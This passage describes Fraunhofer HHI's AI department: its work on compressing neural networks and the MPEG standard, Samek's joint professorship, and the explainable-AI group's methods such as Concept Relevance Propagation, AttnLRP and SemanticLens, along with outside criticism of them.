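Of all the department's work, compression draws most on HHI's past work in video. A network with 25 million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes up 100 megabytes, which is a lot to send to a phone or a camera. To shrink the file, engineers first round each weight to one of a few levels, a step called quantisation. They then encode the levels, using fewer bits for common ones than for rare ones.

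The department's best-known method for this, DeepCABAC, adapts a coder that H.265 uses for video. The coder turns each rounded weight into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is zero and whether it is positive, and keeps updating its estimate of how likely each answer is. An answer with probability p costs about −log₂ p bits. Suppose 90 percent of the weights round to zero. The answer "zero" then costs 0.15 bits and "not zero" costs 3.32, so the average cost of the question is

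0.9 · 0.15 + 0.1 · 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

where a fixed code would need a full bit. The remaining weights need further bits for their sign and size.

Rounding to the nearest level is not always best, because a slightly worse level may be much cheaper to write. The encoder therefore looks for the level that minimises

D + λR

where D is the rounding error, R is the number of bits and λ sets the price of a bit. Take a weight of 0.6, with 0 and 1 as the available levels, and measure the error by its square. Level 1 has an error of 0.16 and level 0 an error of 0.36. If level 1 costs 5 bits, level 0 costs 0.15 and λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.66 and 0.375, and the encoder picks zero. Trellis-based quantisation, another technique the department worked on, makes this choice for a whole sequence of weights together, since the level chosen for one weight affects the options for the next. Video encoders have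 long made the same kind of trade between bits and picture quality.

MPEG, the international committee behind many video standards, adopted a standard for compressing neural networks. HHI has called it MPEG-7 NNR and Samek's BIFOLD profile calls it "MPEG-17 NNC", but both names refer to Part 17 of the MPEG-7 family. Fraunhofer HHI says DeepCABAC, the trellis-based techniques and other work contributed significantly to the standard, and it shares the credit with its own video department. The department is assessing its own work here, but HHI's long record in video standards makes the claim plausible. Samek also told BIFOLD that his collaboration with Wiegand had considerably influenced the standard, and that his work with Wiegand, Müller and other TU Berlin researchers had led to twelve patent registrations. Such research is attractive to a Fraunhofer institute because a patent on a technique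 that a standard requires can bring in licence fees for years.

Compression also matters for federated learning, in which many devices train one model without sharing their data. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central computer, which combines them. With the network of 25 million weights, each device would have to send 100 megabytes per round over many rounds. Compressing the changes can determine whether federated learning is practical over a mobile network.

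The department also works in international committees. It has taken part in a focus group on AI for health since 2018 and one on natural disasters since 2020. Fraunhofer HHI's *News* reports that in July 2023 three international organisations, including the World Health Organization, launched an initiative on AI for health with HHI in a leading role. In December 2024 HHI became chair of another initiative, on resilience to natural hazards. Such work is familiar to HHI because telecommunications institutes are used to working through standards bodies.

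### The professorship

TU Berlin appointed Samek Professor of Machine Learning and Communications from 1 May 2022. He stayed at HHI as head of the AI department, so he now leads both a university group and a Fraunhofer department, as Müller once did. Neither institution's announcement gives his teaching load or the source of his salary.

Samek's plans covered explainable and trustworthy AI, compression and federated learning. With Müller and Montavon, he wanted to extend their explanation methods beyond classification to regression (predicting a number), segmentation (dividing an image into regions) and clustering (grouping unlabelled data). He also said he wanted to use explanations to make models more robust and eventually to audit them. For teaching, he planned an advanced course on machine learning and communications, possibly with a laboratory where students would run federated learning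 on many connected devices.

The professorship matters most for supervising doctorates. Fraunhofer institutes employ doctoral researchers but cannot award the degree, so each researcher needs a university and normally a professor there. HHI wrote in 2022 that Samek had already supervised numerous doctoral theses. Without a chair, he would generally have needed someone like Müller or Wiegand to take formal responsibility for them. As a professor, he can accept candidates himself, examine them at TU Berlin and employ them at HHI. The XAI group depends on this arrangement more than most groups do. Its March 2026 staff list has 26 names below the two heads, and only one of them has a doctoral title, which suggests that most were still working towards one.

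Samek's chair also gives HHI access to BIFOLD's teaching and a supply of students. According to Müller, BIFOLD's lectures drew at most 60 students in the 2010s, while some of its courses now attract up to 1,000. HHI and BIFOLD are also part of "Berlin AI Square", a cluster of AI institutes within a few hundred metres of each other in Charlottenburg. In September 2025 they and others showed their work under that name to Franziska Giffey, Berlin's senator for economic affairs. The name seems to refer to the location more than to an organisation, and the report of the visit mentions no common budget.

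HHI still receives its own funding project by project. Of the AI department's projects with listed dates, six run beyond November 2026, and three of those run until autumn 2028. One of the three is developing an explainable system that helps lawyers by finding documents and using them to answer questions. Another concerns standards for emergency alerts.

In 2025 HHI set out to create a second joint chair, this time with Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. The university's advertisement, *Full S-Professor (W3) in “Explainable AI”* (2025), invited applications by 23 September for a professorship at the highest German pay grade, combined with the post of head of a research unit for explainable AI at HHI. The professor would have a reduced teaching load, and the university expects them to take part in joint research, for instance at BIFOLD. The advertisement does not specify how the new unit would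 relate to the existing XAI group, which Samek and Lapuschkin still led in March 2026.

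## The explainable AI group under Sebastian Lapuschkin since 2021

Sebastian Lapuschkin had worked on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for about seven years when he became head of the XAI group in 2021. His doctoral thesis at TU Berlin was *Opening the Machine Learning Black Box with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). The earliest publication Fraunhofer HHI lists for him is a 2014 preprint about detecting anomalies in cloud applications. In 2015 he named both HHI and Müller's laboratory as his affiliations. By the end of 2016 he named only HHI, as in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016). He has since added an affiliation with the Centre of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence at Technological University Dublin.

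Fraunhofer HHI names both Samek and Lapuschkin as heads of the XAI group but doesn't explain how they divide the work. Samek also runs a department and holds a university chair, so Lapuschkin probably does more of the daily management. They seem to share the scientific direction, since both were corresponding authors on the group's two best-known methods papers and they take turns as last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

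They also supervise doctoral students together. Pahde, who previously worked at SAP and Amazon, names both as doctoral supervisors. The doctorate is on finding and correcting faulty model behaviour, particularly in melanoma detection. Junior researchers lead most of the group's papers. The main studies below have Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer, Jim Berend and Patrick Kahardipraja as first authors. All four were among the 26 staff that Fraunhofer HHI listed under the two heads in March 2026.

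### Concept Relevance Propagation

An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features the network detected there. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap highlights the head, but the viewer has to guess whether the network relied on the colour of a red stripe, the stripe's shape or the black eye. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to distinguish these possibilities. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

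Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) uses the relevance that LRP calculates for neurons inside the network on its way back to the pixels. In image networks these neurons form channels, each of which looks for one pattern at every position in the picture. The user chooses a channel, and CRP sets the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero before continuing backward:

R(i←k) = δ(k) · R(k) · a(i)w(ik) / Σₕ a(h)w(hk)

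Here δ(k) is 1 if neuron k belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula is the basic LRP rule. Suppose the score for "dog" is 8, and the channels for fur, eyes and grass in one layer have relevances of 5, 2 and 1. The heatmap for fur then adds up to 5 and shows where the fur is. Because every step is proportional to the incoming relevance, the heatmaps for all the channels of a layer add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap.

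To learn what a channel represents, the researchers look at the images in which it was most relevant. Earlier methods picked the images that activated the channel most strongly, which can mislead. In one network, several channels responded to both laptop keys and remote control buttons. When the network recognised a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. The pattern was nearly reversed for laptops.

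Most examples come from versions of VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. In a picture of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that the network could still recognise the safe. One of these channels also helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers in pictures with similar watermarks. But it responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web too, so deleting it would also damage legitimate decisions.

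The researchers then tested whether CRP helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants recognised the effect in 89.1 percent of the cases where it was present and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 percent of the cases where it was absent. Grad-CAM, the next best method, reached 74.9 and 52.6 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Yet participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear of the five methods. Participants who saw explanations from integrated gradients, another of the methods, felt the most confident but were the least accurate.

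Achtibat and colleagues note that participants may have differed in their technical training and knew which fault to look for. The study therefore supports using CRP to check for a suspected fault, but not yet to discover an unknown one. The researchers also chose names such as "fur" by interpreting the example images, and a network may spread one concept over several channels. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) builds on CRP with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which sort a model's decisions into typical patterns so that users can spot unusual decisions.

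### AttnLRP and language models

When Fraunhofer HHI (2023) announced CRP in October 2023, Lapuschkin said the group looked forward to applying it to large language models like ChatGPT. These models are transformers, and the existing LRP rules did not fit them well. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, its attention layers calculate how much information to take from the others. The result is a sum of products A · V, where A is an attention weight and V is the information from another token. The model calculates both A and V from the input, but the basic LRP rule is designed for products in which one factor is a fixed weight.

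*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides relevance among the products of attention weights (A) and values (V) in proportion to their size, then splits each product's share equally between A and V. If a sum of two products, 3 and 1, has relevance 8, the products receive 6 and 2, so A and V each get 3 from the larger product and 1 from the smaller one. For softmax, the function that turns raw scores into attention weights, the method uses a local linear approximation. It passes relevance unchanged through the layers that rescale the model's activity, because a linear approximation there would lose almost all the relevance.

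Müller's laboratory had already adapted LRP to transformers. In 2022 Ali, Schnake, Montavon, Müller and two others published CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance passes through the softmax. The HHI researchers were now comparing their work with that of their old partners.

For this comparison they used a test derived from pixel-flipping. They replaced the most relevant parts of the input first, repeated the test with the least relevant parts first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means a better ranking. For question answering, they counted how often the most relevant token was within the correct answer.

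| Method | ViT-B-16, images (86 million weights): area | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia (7 billion): area | Mixtral 8x7b (47 billion): answer found | Flan-T5-XL (3 billion): answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |
| CP-LRP as published in 2022 | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| AtMan, which suppresses tokens | 0.70 | 3.31 | 86% | 88% |
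| Random order | 0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |

AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column, but the new attention rules do not account for all of its lead. On the image model, CP-LRP's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost level with AttnLRP, when the researchers gave it a different rule for ordinary layers that favours positive contributions. The attention rules therefore added little there. AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP was much larger on Mixtral, which has more of the nonlinear operations that the older rules handle badly. But AtMan outscored AttnLRP there on a second measure, the overlap between the highlighted text and the answer.

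AttnLRP also takes little compute. Methods that suppress one token at a time need about a thousand model runs for a thousand-token prompt, while even a memory-saving version of AttnLRP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

Because AttnLRP also assigns relevance scores to neurons inside the model, the researchers could look for those that contributed to a particular word. Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, completed a sentence about where polar bears live with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, the researchers found a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the two neurons affect the output, but a few chosen prompts cannot show how often such edits work.

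Achtibat and colleagues noted that users still had to tune a parameter for vision transformers and that nobody had studied how rounding a model's weights to save memory affects the explanations. They also conceded that replacing tokens can produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, which makes the test less reliable.

### SemanticLens

With CRP, a person still has to look at example images to work out what each channel does. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated this step with a second network, a CLIP-type model. Such models learn from pictures and captions to give an image and a matching text similar vectors (lists of numbers).

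For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, usually 30, and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. The second network turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron's meaning. A user can then type "watermark" and find the neurons whose vectors are closest in direction to the word's vector. CRP also shows how relevant each of those neurons was to an individual decision.

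The main demonstration used ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier with about 25 million weights. A search for "person" found, among others, a neuron for dark skin, which the classifier used to recognise steel drums. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed valid features, such as curved horns, and accidental ones, and compared the neurons relevant to the class with both lists. The classifier relied partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people to recognise oxen.

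They checked this with generated pictures that contained the accidental features but no ox. Real ox photographs scored higher for "ox" than pictures with only one of these features more than 98 percent of the time. When the pictures combined all three, the figure fell to 91 percent, and the classifier ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of them. This test is stronger evidence than the neuron labels because it does not depend on the second network interpreting the neurons correctly.

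Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for 26 more of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found accidental or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel". The result depends on which features the researchers counted as valid. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, or to something very abstract, match the text labels poorly. CRP was not yet available for vision transformers, so the researchers had to approximate the cropping for those models. The second network is also a black box, and its mistakes about an image can carry over to the neuron's label.

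Fraunhofer HHI presents SemanticLens as the first tool to allow this kind of systematic analysis, but Dreyer and colleagues themselves discuss earlier tools that label neurons automatically, such as Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. The main contribution of SemanticLens is to combine such labels with training data and the neurons' relevance to individual decisions.

### Attention heads and the correction of models

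The group has since used AttnLRP to study how language models answer questions. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat et al., 2025) examines when a model relies on text in its prompt and when it relies on what it learned in training. One prompt contains the statement that the boxer Mike Tyson was a firefighter, followed by a question about what work he has done. The model can answer from the prompt or from its training.

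The study covered Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each attention layer has many heads that work in parallel, and Llama has 1,024 heads in total. The researchers used AttnLRP to measure each head's average contribution when the model answered from a false text and when it answered from memory. They subtracted one average from the other and selected the 100 heads with the highest results and the 100 with the lowest.

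Switching off 20 of the heads the researchers had identified reduced Llama's share of correct answers by between 14 and 64 percent, depending on the setting, while switching off random heads made hardly any difference. The researchers also copied the output of heads that process the question into a run where the prompt contained a biography but no question. Llama then answered the missing question correctly in about 95 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for random heads. These interventions show that the heads affect Llama's answers, whether or not AttnLRP's relevance scores are exactly right.

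A simple detector trained on the attention heads that copy text could identify whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. Given one answer of each kind, it ranked them correctly at least 94 percent of the time. This could help users check where a chatbot's claim came from. Kahardipraja and colleagues caution that they left out the layers between the attention layers, which also store facts, and worked mainly on question answering. The heads they had found did not transfer to translation, so they had to identify a new set.

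The group has also recently worked on correcting models. One approach finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted concept, such as a watermark, and removes it. The direction that best detects the concept can be the wrong one to remove. In the earlier two-sensor example, a stronger signal changes only one reading, but editing along the detector's direction would also change the noise reading. Pahde, Dreyer and others therefore proposed using the direction in which the concept changes the activity, in a paper that Fraunhofer HHI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists for the ICLR conference in April 2025. The paper uses the distinction that Kindermans, Müller and colleagues made in their 2017 criticism of LRP. A July 2025 paper from the group deals with concepts that tend to occur together, where removing one may remove the other.

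In a July 2025 article by Fraunhofer HHI, Samek predicted that the field would move from explaining decisions afterwards to interactive explanation, which may also let users send information back to the model. This is still mostly a plan for the group. One difficulty is that, in the CRP study, the explanations that helped people most were also the ones they found least clear.

### Who writes the papers now

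CRP, AttnLRP, SemanticLens and the study of attention heads are essentially HHI's own work, since all their authors belong to HHI. Only Samek and Wiegand also give TU Berlin and BIFOLD as affiliations, and both have their main research posts at HHI. Nobody from Müller's laboratory is an author. The announcement of CRP nevertheless presented it as a joint achievement of HHI, TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and BIFOLD lists the attention-head study among its own publications.

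Müller co-wrote nine of the ten journal articles that Lapuschkin lists from 2015 to 2020, but only four of the thirteen from 2021 to 2023, and none of the four from 2023. They still sometimes published together, as in the 2023 reply to critics who test LRP by randomising networks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a 2026 PLOS ONE article by Lapuschkin, Müller, Samek and two others. That article is probably older work, because the same five people posted a preprint on XAI software in 2021.

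Cooperation with TU Berlin continues mainly through Samek. In 2024, Samek, Müller, Montavon and two others published a method for explaining how algorithms group unlabelled data, a subject Samek had planned to pursue as a professor. In March 2025, Samek, Müller and Montavon published a paper with other colleagues on Clever Hans effects in models that learn without labels. Lapuschkin and Samek also wrote a 2025 article with Montavon on explaining how uncertain a prediction is.

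### Recognition, use and criticism from outside

In December 2024, Fraunhofer HHI (2024) reported that the business newspaper Handelsblatt had named Samek and Lapuschkin among Germany's top AI researchers in its AI Atlas. The ranking used AI patents registered since 2017, relevant publications since 2020, and citations. Counting patents favours people at applied institutes, and none of the criteria measures whether a method gives correct explanations. Samek also lists several awards from 2025, including one for highly cited researchers. The journal *Information Fusion* gave its 2025 best paper award to an article he wrote with 18 others, which sets out open problems for the field rather than presenting one of the group's methods.

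Use by other researchers is better evidence that the methods are practical. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series. It averages the size of each input's relevance over many examples to estimate which variables influence which others. The stated reasons for choosing this version are efficiency and simplicity.

Critics have focused on the rules for transformers. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object that existing versions ignore positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens. Without it, a transformer could not properly distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". If LRP assigns no relevance to position, part of the total relevance is lost, which breaks the conservation rule, and the explanation cannot show that word order mattered. Their colleagues include Lior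 Wolf, who helped develop CP-LRP with Müller's laboratory, and Hila Chefer, who developed some of the methods that AttnLRP outperformed. The critics still call LRP one of the most promising approaches and want to repair it.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the simpler standard of removing one part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. The results may differ partly because LRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. Suppose the product a · b · c has relevance 8. If the program first multiplies a by b, then c receives 4, and a and b receive 2 each. If it first multiplies b by c, then a receives 4. The product is the same in both cases, but the explanation depends on the order in which the program multiplies the numbers.
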